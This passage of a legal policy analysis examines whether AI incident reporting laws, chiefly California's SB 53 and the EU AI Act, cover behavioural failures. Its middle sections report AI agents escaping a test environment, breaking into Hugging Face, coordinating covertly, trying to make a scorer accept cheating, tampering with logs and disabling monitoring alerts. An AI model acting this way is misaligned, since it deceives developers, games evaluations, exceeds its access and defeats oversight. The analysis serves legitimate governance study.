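| Access to model weights | Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results | A foreign intelligence service copies the weights, and nobody has yet come to harm |
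| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | An unsupervised model's cyberattack costs businesses $400 million |
| Loss of control | Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury | An agent escapes from a test and deletes a city's property records |
| Deception of the developer | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | A model deceives its users |

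The second and fourth categories depend on the meaning of "catastrophic risk". As in the rules on internal-use summaries, this means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
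- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Property includes intangible property, so stolen code or data could count toward the $1 billion. A risk from information that people could easily find elsewhere does not count. An earlier draft set the threshold at 100 deaths and would have sent the reports to the Attorney General, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

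The words "single incident" exclude harm that an ongoing problem causes through many separate events. If a chatbot made thousands of people slightly more likely to harm themselves, far more than 50 could die without any one event killing more than one person.

Arnold and Llerena point out that the first three categories all require actual harm. They consider this an exceptionally high threshold for a basic, low-burden reporting requirement, because the government would mostly learn what it already knows from a law that covers only mass harm. Their argument is convincing for the second category, since the government would already know about a cyberattack that caused a billion dollars of damage, but it is less convincing for the first and third, where one injury is enough. The police might know that a factory robot had crushed a worker's hand without knowing that an AI agent had taken over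 the robot's controls.

These categories exclude most harmful outputs. For example, a user may die by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot whose weights haven't been stolen and which its developer can still switch off. The statute doesn't define "loss of control," so a lawyer could argue that it covers a chatbot that ignores its developer's safety rules, but then every disobeyed instruction would count. California deals with suicide and companion chatbots in other laws.

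Manipulation of users is not covered either, because the fourth category includes only deception of the developer. A dangerous capability is not an incident, so the state would learn of it only through the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send.

### Whether the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was known to have been hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the first three categories did not apply. Arnold and Llerena examined the fourth category later that month, when little beyond OpenAI's first announcement was public, and concluded that the intrusion was arguably not reportable.

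The model must first have used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have done this, since they bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents may have just used every available means, and no public account at that point showed that they had tried to hide their actions. Breaking out of a closed test environment through a software flaw evades a control without necessarily deceiving anyone.

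The August investigations strengthened the case for deception. The agents had coordinated on a message board that KALW's *Lawmakers demand more safeguards on OpenAI, following cyber attack* (2026) describes as covert. Redwood Research's investigator found that the agents had spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating and had tried to tamper with logs. Falsifying a log is an attempt to mislead whoever reads it, which is close to the ordinary meaning of deception. The message board is weaker evidence, because an OpenAI team could read the messages and had noticed them in May.

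The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI did not design it to make agents deceive their developer or attack a real company, so Arnold and Llerena say this condition is arguably met. The condition excludes some worrying evidence, however. OpenAI found that its Astra model could sometimes evade monitoring, but mostly when testers had told it to.

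Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet. The agents showed they could carry out cyberattacks by themselves, which makes a disaster more likely, but so do most improvements in AI. An intrusion with little financial damage and no injuries is also far less severe than an event that kills more than 50 people.

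The best contrary reading begins with the definition of catastrophic risk, which lists an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control. The agents did both. Whether an event falls in the category also depends on what it demonstrates about risk, not how much damage it caused. If a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system fails during a drill, the failure demonstrates a risk even though no radiation escapes. The legislature's findings at the start of the act support this reading. There, the legislature names AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers and says that incident reports should inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

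The word "increased" complicates the contrary reading because the act doesn't give a baseline. The risk had clearly grown compared with what OpenAI knew in early May, since agents meant to work separately had organized an attack together. The increase is less obvious compared with other advanced models, because Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organizations during tests. The definition also requires a foreseeable path to mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the only customer content the agents had reached was five datasets apparently connected with hacking tests.

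After the August reports, the first two conditions look likely to be met, and the third may or may not be. A company could therefore decide in good faith not to report. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state took the narrow view and said the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

Arnold and Llerena's broader objection still holds despite the new evidence. Someone usually has to investigate to find out whether a model deceived its developer or whether an event shows increased risk. Investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI with access to the agents' records before they could describe the agents' motives. A report is supposed to help the government decide whether to investigate, but under SB 53 the developer needs the results of an investigation to know whether it must report.

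#### The bill Newsom vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blames the narrow definition on Newsom's September 2024 veto of his earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. These included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of the controls around a model, so the state wouldn't have had to show that the agents deceived anyone.

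SB 1047 would not have fully settled the matter, because an event still had to demonstrably increase the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain kinds of cyberattack. OpenAI could have made the same argument that stealing test answers is far from a catastrophe, though it would have had one fewer argument to make. The bill also covered only models that met its thresholds for computing power and training cost.

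### OpenAI's proposed amendment

On 21 August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company as the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the act to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

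OpenAI defined a serious incident as behavior that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise confidential information held by that party. This is a much lower threshold than 50 casualties. Because it says "could", the definition would also cover a failed attempt, such as an agent finding a way into another company's files but losing its connection before copying them.

The proposal would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion and probably the one at Australia's Medicare portal, where an agent got past the site's refusals and retrieved non-public data. It probably would not have covered the agents' use of a German programming site as a message board, because most of their messages were on pages any visitor could edit.

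The definition is also still based on security, specifically the confidentiality of other organizations' information, so an agent that deleted a hospital's records without reading them might fall outside it. An agent that disabled its own developer's monitoring would also fall outside it, though the separate cybersecurity rules might require a report. A chatbot that encouraged suicide would clearly fall outside it. The proposal covers the type of failure that had just embarrassed OpenAI but would add little for other kinds.

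Its emphasis on training and evaluation partly misses the law's main problem. SB 53 already covers an unreleased model once it passes the computing threshold. The Hugging Face agents fell outside the law mainly because their behavior didn't meet the definition's harm and risk requirements. Extending the act to earlier stages would help with models still below the threshold, as would a monitoring duty for developers that would otherwise not detect incidents to report.

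The proposal came ten days before California's legislative session ended on 31 August. The legislature passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on the last day, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, and Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto them. None of the bills appears to have changed SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations that check AI models for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors.

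On 18 November, California's Government Operations Agency recommended more incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown of a model, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The agency worked with Cal OES, the emergency services office that receives the incident reports, and consulted four outside experts. These are proposals for the legislature, and statutes passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028 unless passed as urgent measures by a two-thirds vote.

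### The Attorney General's subpoena and lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced in September that his office was investigating the Hugging Face intrusion. At the end of the month he subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a broader inquiry into its other incidents and cybersecurity risks, according to CBS News. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that demanded transparency from the company about the Hugging Face intrusion.

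Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company told his investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these cases public by the time he filed. IBTimes UK cautions that this doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that Bonta also says OpenAI did not give the state detailed information on dozens of the incidents.

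If the figures are right, the state's investigation of the company after a scandal uncovered more than 50 losses of control that the public had not heard of. That number is the closest thing available to a measure of what SB 53 misses, but Bonta uses "loss of control" more broadly than the statute's third category, which requires an injury. Some of the 80 cases may also have been trivial, such as an agent that briefly reached a website it was not supposed to visit.

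One of the alleged incidents is an example of a failure that a developer might not have to report. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run allegedly escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but human reviewers took another two hours to stop the run. Nobody was hurt, so the event could qualify as a critical safety incident only under the deception category.

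Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes another possible case. According to Bonta, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The fourth category describes subverting the developer's monitoring, and the exclusion for designed tests would not apply if the agents did this during ordinary work. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether switching off an alert counted as deception and demonstrated increased catastrophic risk.

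The caption of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair, and fraudulent business practices, so a violation of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it. But Bonta's main allegation concerns how OpenAI tested its models and what it told the public about its oversight, so it does not depend on whether the company owed the state an incident report.

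Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the intrusion and would keep sharing information with the Attorney General's office.

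A lawsuit can uncover far more than a reporting form, but it comes late and may make companies more careful about what they write down. Bonta's case relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. Under the EU's Code of Practice, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but SB 53 has no such provision.

### What a report contains and who may read it

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The shorter deadline applies only to critical safety incidents. If an agent has broken into a water company's control system and could poison the supply tomorrow, but has not hurt anyone or deceived its developer, the law does not clearly require a report within 24 hours.

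Counsel Stack, a legal database, reproduces the section that sets out the reporting procedure. The report must include four pieces of information:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain description
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

The developer may amend the report later but does not have to. California does not require the report to give the cause, the other organizations affected, or what the company has done to prevent a repeat. A bank that reports a computer failure under the EU's DORA has to explain much more. A developer could satisfy the California requirements in a paragraph, so reporting takes little work, which weakens the argument that requiring reports of more kinds of incidents would be a heavy burden.

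Members of the public can also report incidents through the Cal OES portal, so Hugging Face could have filed a report itself, although it could not have named the developer in the first days. Cal OES must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

A frontier developer also may not retaliate against certain employees for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. These rules could bring out warnings that don't meet the definition of an incident, like those from the team that first noticed the agents' messages in May. They only help if an employee recognizes how serious the danger is and is willing to take the risk of reporting it.

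Incident reports are confidential and exempt from the California Public Records Act, which normally lets people request government documents. Cal OES or the Attorney General may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

The list of recipients does not include the victim or a foreign government. If SB 53 had covered the Medicare intrusion, OpenAI's report would have been due by 27 August, because it had recorded the case by 12 August. That deadline was two weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to California officials, and the act would not have required them to tell the Australian government. In the Hugging Face case, the deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI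 told the company and the public.

#### The first annual summary

Outsiders will have to rely on an anonymized, aggregated annual summary of the incidents Cal OES has reviewed. The first is due to the legislature and the governor on 1 January 2027. The official listing for this summary, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, does not yet show a filing. As of early December 2026, the state does not appear to have published the number of reports received.

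The first summary may be hard to interpret. A total of zero could mean that no serious incidents occurred, that developers failed to detect them, or that they occurred but did not meet the definition. Only the last explanation already has fairly good support, from the state's own position on Hugging Face. If the total is small, Cal OES might leave out useful details, because few companies train models above the threshold and a detailed account of one incident could identify the developer.

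*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that SB 53 should produce evidence to guide later policy, and that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Cal OES could help by publishing how many reports came from developers, how many came from the public, and how many it rejected as outside the law's definition. These figures would reveal little about any company. Many rejected reports would show that people were seeing AI failures that the law doesn't cover.

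### The federal position

No federal law imposes a general duty to report AI behavioral failures. Some industry-specific rules cover them, such as the federal order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. The SEC rule and CIRCIA cover only security incidents.

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News. A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty for doing so. In 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, and SB 53 remains in force.

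Of the bills before Congress, Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act addresses incident reporting most directly. Its seven-day deadline is about half as long as California's, and it covers discoveries of dangerous capabilities, which California's definition leaves out. The three broader bills that would create a federal AI regulator are also pending. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it and restart the committee process.

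Under SB 53, Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's, and a developer may then choose to follow that standard instead. The federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California, so the state could stop receiving them from developers that choose it. A developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it would still violate California law. Because the standard can be a guidance document, California could enforce federal reporting advice that is not otherwise binding.

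## Missing reports or duplicate reports

Companies usually complain that reporting laws make them report the same event too many times, while people worried about AI failures complain that many of them go unreported. Both complaints can be accurate because they concern different events. A data leak through an AI tool can trigger several reporting duties at once, while a chatbot's harmful advice may trigger none.

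### Counting the reports from one leak

Suppose a bank in Lisbon installs an AI assistant that reads customers' emails and drafts replies. A criminal sends an email containing hidden instructions, and the assistant sends him the account details of 40,000 customers. The bank discovers the leak at 9 a.m. on a Monday and classifies it as a major incident at noon.

The bank and the company that made the assistant would then have to file these reports:

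- Under DORA, the bank owes its financial supervisor a first notice by 4 p.m. on Monday, an intermediate report within 72 hours of that notice, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.
- Under the GDPR, the bank must notify the data protection authority by 9 a.m. on Thursday.
- Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the assistant's maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a criminal is exploiting its product, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report after it has a fix.

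That makes seven reports about a single email, and the bank would probably have to write to its customers as well. If the bank sends its first notice as late as the law allows, it must send two authorities separate accounts of the same leak on Thursday, one in the morning and one in the afternoon. The AI Act probably requires no further report from the bank, because drafting replies is not a high-risk use, but the provider of the underlying model would have to consider whether the leak falls under the Code of Practice's category for cybersecurity breaches.

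*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists three parallel reporting duties that one agent's data leak could trigger, under NIS2, the GDPR and DORA. A single organization will rarely have all three, because banks follow DORA instead of NIS2 and hospitals are not subject to DORA. The EU plans a single portal where one notification would satisfy all three laws, but this would not change which events must be reported.

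### The US patchwork

In September 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave Congress an inventory of federal rules on reporting cyber incidents. It listed 45 existing requirements run by 22 agencies, according to Insurance Journal's *US Federal Agencies Aim to Streamline ‘Hodgepodge’ of Cyber Reporting Rules* (2023). *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023), a law firm's alert, puts the total at 52 when proposed rules are included. TechTarget reports that the rules differed in their definitions, deadlines, reporting channels and required content. DHS recommended a model definition of a reportable incident that each agency could adapt.

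Three years later, the overlap remains. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, a July 2024 report from Congress's audit office, listed harmonization among the difficulties DHS was having with CIRCIA. That law will add another reporting duty, and Mondaq notes that defense contractors and publicly traded companies will still have to report under their own rules. CISA has acknowledged that many commenters asked for lighter burdens, clearer definitions and better alignment with other federal rules, according to MeriTalk.

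Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule into existing requirements. Companies cannot check this until CISA publishes the rule.

There are good arguments for simplifying the reporting rules. The people who know enough to write the reports are often the people trying to stop the attack. Because definitions differ, a company's lawyers have to classify one event several times, and hurried reports to different agencies may contradict each other. Sidhu and colleagues point out that wider mandatory reporting also burdens the authorities that receive the reports, particularly if staff have to review each one by hand.

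Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would be cumbersome for AI companies and might not produce useful information (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, 2025).

These arguments are convincing for the Lisbon leak, but they depend on several laws applying to the same event. If the bank's assistant had instead told 40,000 customers that no hardship scheme existed, the bank would not have had to report it. Adding more rules that apply only to security incidents would not change that. DHS counted only cyber reporting rules, so a company could comply with all 45 without having to report what its chatbot told customers.

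*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a tamper-evident log of an agent's actions, which a company could reuse at each stage of reporting. This would save time after a leak, but the paper acknowledges that the log would not determine whether an incident must be reported.

### A survey of twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence of missing reporting duties. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched the official texts of twenty jurisdictions for provisions on general-purpose AI, including any duty or recommendation to report a serious incident. They used the OECD's definition of a serious incident, which lists harms similar to those in the EU AI Act. They recorded a confirmed absence only when a completed search found nothing, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

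The study covered twenty jurisdictions. It found 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of reporting and 78 confirmed absences. Because the absences outnumber the jurisdictions, they seem to be mostly laws and guidance documents that deal with general-purpose AI in some other way but contain nothing on reporting. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, which is a clearer measure of missing duties. Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have none at all, while France and Germany have only the duties that come from EU law.

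Nineteen of the 27 provisions set no consequence for failing to report. Only two articles of the EU AI Act and one Brazilian rule set both a deadline and a consequence. The Brazilian rule requires a report within 72 hours when generative AI causes harm in the judiciary.

Of the nine provisions that apply to AI model providers, only three are binding and in force, all in the EU AI Act. Elsewhere in the sample, model providers currently have no binding duty to report serious incidents. The sample excludes the United States and China, so it does not cover California's law. South Korea has binding rules for model providers, yet its AI law creates no reporting channel, and its only reporting provision is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies.

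The survey may overstate the gap. It covers only rules aimed at general-purpose AI, so it would miss an ordinary product safety law that requires a manufacturer to report a dangerous toy, including one with a chatbot. It also records what the texts require rather than what companies do. Japan has no binding AI rule in the sample, but a Japanese expert consulted for the survey said companies there treat a ministry's guidance as an order. The survey's framework is also based partly on the EU AI Act, which helps explain why the EU does best.

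A second survey, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), found a similar pattern. The conference, an international organization based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The survey used a looser standard than Schwab's and covered a different set of countries, so it does not confirm Schwab's exact figures.

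### Borrowed channels and their old triggers

Many governments send AI reports through an existing reporting channel instead of building a new one. Eight of the 27 provisions do this, using channels for financial crime, cyber incidents, data and health breaches, or online safety. Schwab and colleagues see good reasons for this: the regulator already has power over the companies, the companies know where to send a report, and the government may not need a new law.

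An existing reporting channel that is reused for AI problems tends to keep its original reporting criteria, so it can miss some AI failures. Suppose a country asks its banks to report AI problems through the system for suspicious transactions. One bank's AI adviser then persuades hundreds of pensioners to put their savings into a product that is far too risky for them. Each transfer is lawful, so none looks suspicious. No data leaks and the service stays online, so the data protection and cybersecurity channels would not receive a report either.

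This finding concerns the rules as written, since Schwab and colleagues did not observe which reports regulators receive. The problem is not inevitable, because Israel and India have each adapted a borrowed reporting trigger to mention AI.

### Which laws catch which failures

The table shows how the three main groups of laws apply to the four kinds of behavioral failure. "Missed" means the law does not require an incident report for a typical case. The result could differ in rare cases, such as a harmful output that also leaks data.

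| Failure | Security-based regimes | EU AI Act, as it applies now | US state frontier AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | Missed | Caught if serious harm follows and the provider of a model with systemic risk suspects a link; otherwise missed | Missed, except in a catastrophe |
| Manipulation of users | Missed | Doubtful: a suicide can count, but slow dependence probably does not | Missed; only deceiving the developer can count |
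| Loss of control | Doubtful: caught if an agent compromises data or a service, but usually the victim has to report | Doubtful: the Code of Practice covers serious cyberattacks, but tests on unreleased models may be exempt | Doubtful: caught if someone is injured, or if deceiving the developer shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Dangerous capability discovery | Missed | Missed as an incident; a model report may mention it | Missed as an incident; a summary of internal risk assessments may mention it |

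Three types of event are now reportable only under AI-specific laws. In the EU, a provider of one of the largest models must report a death if it suspects its chatbot contributed. A developer that has signed the Code must also report a serious cyberattack by its own model, whereas security law requires the victim to report it. In California, a developer must report an injury caused by loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives the developer. New York's law will impose the same duties from January 2027.

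This is a small improvement over security law. All three duties apply only to developers of very large models, so no column of the table covers a companion app built on a small model. The EU's duty for high-risk systems will cover some smaller companies from December 2027, but not the makers of ordinary companion apps.

The bottom row is the weakest, because no law in the table treats a dangerous capability as an incident.

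### How a rule against duplication can open a gap

The AI Act has its own rule against duplicate reports. Article 73(9) (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers providers of high-risk AI systems for sensitive purposes, such as credit scoring, if another EU law already gives them "equivalent" reporting duties. Under the AI Act, these providers have to report only infringements of fundamental rights, not deaths, serious harm to health or property, or disrupted infrastructure. Article 73(10) applies the same limit to medical devices.

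The Act does not list the equivalent laws, but according to the law firm Jones Walker, the Commission's draft guidance names NIS2, DORA and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER), which requires operators of essential services to withstand events such as floods and sabotage. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that providers in these sectors would report harm to health only under the sector's own law. The firm welcomes this because duplicate reporting was one of businesses' biggest concerns.

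The arrangement makes sense for medical devices. EU device law requires manufacturers to report an incident that led, or might have led, to a death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. If an AI system in an insulin pump miscalculates a dose and a patient collapses, the manufacturer must already report the collapse, so a second report would add little.

It works less well when the other duty depends on a security failure. Suppose a private health insurer builds its own AI system to assess applicants, which the Act treats as a high-risk use. The system wrongly rates a woman as too risky to insure, even though her file is accurate and nobody has tampered with the software. She postpones heart treatment because she cannot afford it, and has a heart attack.

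Without Article 73(9), the insurer would probably have to report the heart attack to the national authority within 15 days, because it is serious harm to health and the AI Act covers indirect harm. Latham & Watkins notes that the draft guidance counts a loan refusal based on a flawed AI assessment as an example of indirect causation, and the refusal of insurance is similar. But insurers are subject to DORA. If DORA's duty is equivalent, the insurer does not have to report the heart attack under the AI Act. It does not have to report it under DORA either, because the system's security was never compromised. Article 73(9) was meant to prevent duplicate reports, but in this case it would mean that no report is required.

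A lawyer might still argue for a report under the AI Act on fundamental rights grounds, because a false risk rating is inaccurate personal data and the GDPR requires accuracy. That argument might succeed, but it would mean using a data protection principle to report a medical harm.

A better argument is that DORA's duty is not equivalent. The AI Act's duty depends on harm, while DORA's depends mainly on a compromise of security, so the two are not obviously equivalent just because both require a report to a regulator. The purpose of the rule also supports this reading, since there is no duplication to prevent when only one law covers the event. On this view, the insurer would still have to report the heart attack.

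A strict test of equivalence might exempt almost nobody, leaving Article 73(9) with little effect, because few EU laws require reports of harm from AI systems used for sensitive purposes. Under the Article's wording, the exemption also depends on whether the provider is subject to another law with equivalent duties, not on whether that law covers the particular event. A court could avoid both problems by applying the exemption only when the other law requires a report of the event, although that would stretch the wording.

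The stricter reading seems better, because the European Commission's reading can remove a report of serious harm without replacing it. But the Commission's draft guidance names NIS2 and DORA, and a company that followed it would have a reasonable defense. The guidance does not bind the courts. It could also still change, because the Commission asked the public for examples of how the duty interacts with other reporting laws.

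This gap matters only when the regulated company is the provider of the AI system. If the insurer had bought the system from a software company that is not subject to DORA or a similar law, the software company would have the full reporting duty under the AI Act. Because of the postponement to December 2027, the rule is not yet removing any reports.

The US offers a safer model. Under CIRCIA, a company may skip its report to CISA if it reports to another federal agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA, according to National Law Review. The EU exception, as the Commission reads it, requires only that another law exist, so it can apply even when no agency receives a report.

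### How large the gap is

There seems to be no reliable estimate of how many AI failures cybersecurity and privacy reporting laws miss. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which sorts cases from the AI Incident Database by type of risk, has a privacy and security category, but that category's share of incidents would not be the share these laws catch. The category includes cases in which a system correctly infers something private about a person, which may not involve any breach. A fraud case in another category might involve stolen data that a company did have to report.

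No published study appears to have applied the legal triggers to a large sample of real incidents, which a proper estimate would require. The closest is Agarwal and Nene's list of mostly hypothetical telephone network failures, just over half of which were neither cybersecurity incidents nor data protection violations.

Even a careful count of the incidents in public databases would be biased. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examines how much these databases can reveal about AI harms. They rely on news reports, which cover only a fraction of the harm, and they favor sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or widespread ones.

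A rising count is also hard to interpret. The OECD's database recorded almost 50 percent more incidents in October 2025 than in April, according to Bloomberg Government. Mengesha and colleagues explain that more people may be using AI, each use may be causing more harm, or journalists may be paying more attention.

As a test case, they searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. For 2024 they found two cases, both suicides. For 2025 they found twelve entries, of which six were individual cases, three were safety tests, and three combined many cases, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. The estimate for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, nearly all of which must come from entries that do not describe individual people. The range is rough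 because a language model did the matching and counting, but it suggests that the six people whose stories reached the news were a tiny part of the total.

This bias could raise or lower the share of privacy and security cases. Breach notification laws force companies to reveal leaks, which gives journalists more of them to write about, but a newspaper is more likely to cover a teenager's death than a leaked spreadsheet. The databases can show that a kind of failure happens, but not how common it is compared with other kinds.

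### Whether courts, journalists and regulators are enough

Someone could accept that the reports are missing and still doubt that a new duty is necessary, since many of these failures have become public anyway. A lawsuit revealed Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT, and journalists and researchers exposed the Grok images and OpenAI's agents on the German website. California's Attorney General learned of dozens of other OpenAI incidents by investigating.

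In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and about two thousand similar lawsuits were awaiting the result. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) describes this as part of a broader trend of courts applying product liability law to software. Unlike incident reports, lawsuits can compensate victims and expose internal documents.

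But most of these cases became public because someone outside the company noticed something. No outsider noticed the Medicare intrusion, which came to light only because OpenAI searched its own records. A list of failures exposed by outsiders cannot show how many they missed. California's lawsuit provides a partial check. If its figures are right, the public had heard of only about a third of the losses of control that OpenAI reported to the state's investigators.

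Outsiders also tend to discover failures late. Lawsuits usually begin after someone has been hurt, and journalists need a victim or a visible trace of the failure. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, told Bloomberg Government that the US government typically learns about AI failures from the media, unlike failures in aviation or medicine.

The threat of lawsuits can discourage companies from recording AI failures, which leaves courts with less evidence. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argues that this threat is why companies have not built incident collections of their own. A victim's lawyer would most want an honest internal record of what went wrong and why, so the companies best placed to understand a failure have a reason not to write one.

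A reporting duty would not necessarily remove this problem, because a report can also be used as evidence. Thierer warns that reporting could lead to litigation, which would make a mandate harder to pass. The Future Society argues instead that a company that reports and fixes failures has proof that it acted responsibly. Who is right probably depends on whether a law limits the use of reports in court. India's proposed national AI incident database is an unusual attempt to address this legal risk, because it would separate reporting from penalties, according to Schwab and colleagues.

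McGregor advises governments to start with AI security incidents, even though his own database covers every kind of harm. Governments know how to collect security data, and companies object less to reporting it because it adds less to their legal liability. He suggests they expand to other failures once they have the staff and experience.

This may be the easiest option politically, but in a country with strong breach laws it would begin with the events that companies most likely report already. The new reports would still help if they identified the AI system involved, which many current forms do not require. The Lisbon bank's supervisor would then learn that an assistant had leaked the data, but not that the same assistant had given 40,000 customers the wrong advice.

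## Proposals for a trigger that covers behavior

A reporting law can catch behavioral failures only if its trigger describes them. Researchers have proposed several triggers that do not depend on a security failure, but hardly anyone has tested them on real events. Gomez and colleagues tested ten incidents, including the Grok images and psychological harm from chatbots, and found no earlier work that had tested such triggers on real events.

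### A test on ten incidents

Their criteria decide whether an AI incident needs a joint response by several countries. Most reporting duties set a lower bar, so an incident that fails this test may still deserve a report to a national regulator. The team began with 27 features that existing laws and safety frameworks consider. It kept those that several frameworks share and that an assessor could judge with limited information. This left eight criteria, which the assessor takes in order:

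1. AI must have helped to cause the incident.
2. No existing exclusion, such as one for military use, may apply.
3. The incident goes straight to escalation if a model helped someone toward a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if its weights got out, or if its developer lost control of it.
4. If the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, the assessor judges them as a group.
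5. The harm must be of a recognized type and reach at least the fourth of five levels of severity.
6. Containing the incident must require several countries to cooperate.
7. Permanent damage in one country may have effects in others.
8. A near miss may have revealed a weakness that other systems or countries share.

An incident qualifies for escalation if it meets the third criterion, or if it is both severe and too widespread for one country to contain. A near miss with wider implications leads to an alert, which means sharing information or offering help. The assessor discards incidents that meet none of these conditions.

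| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| A group linked to the Chinese state uses Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Grok makes sexual images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funds mass-produced fake news | Escalate |
| A Russian network of more than 280 websites plants propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |
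| Researchers find the database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed online | Alert |
| An AI coding agent publicly attacks a software maintainer who rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian authorities stop an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role is unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn the authorities about a future school shooter | Discard |

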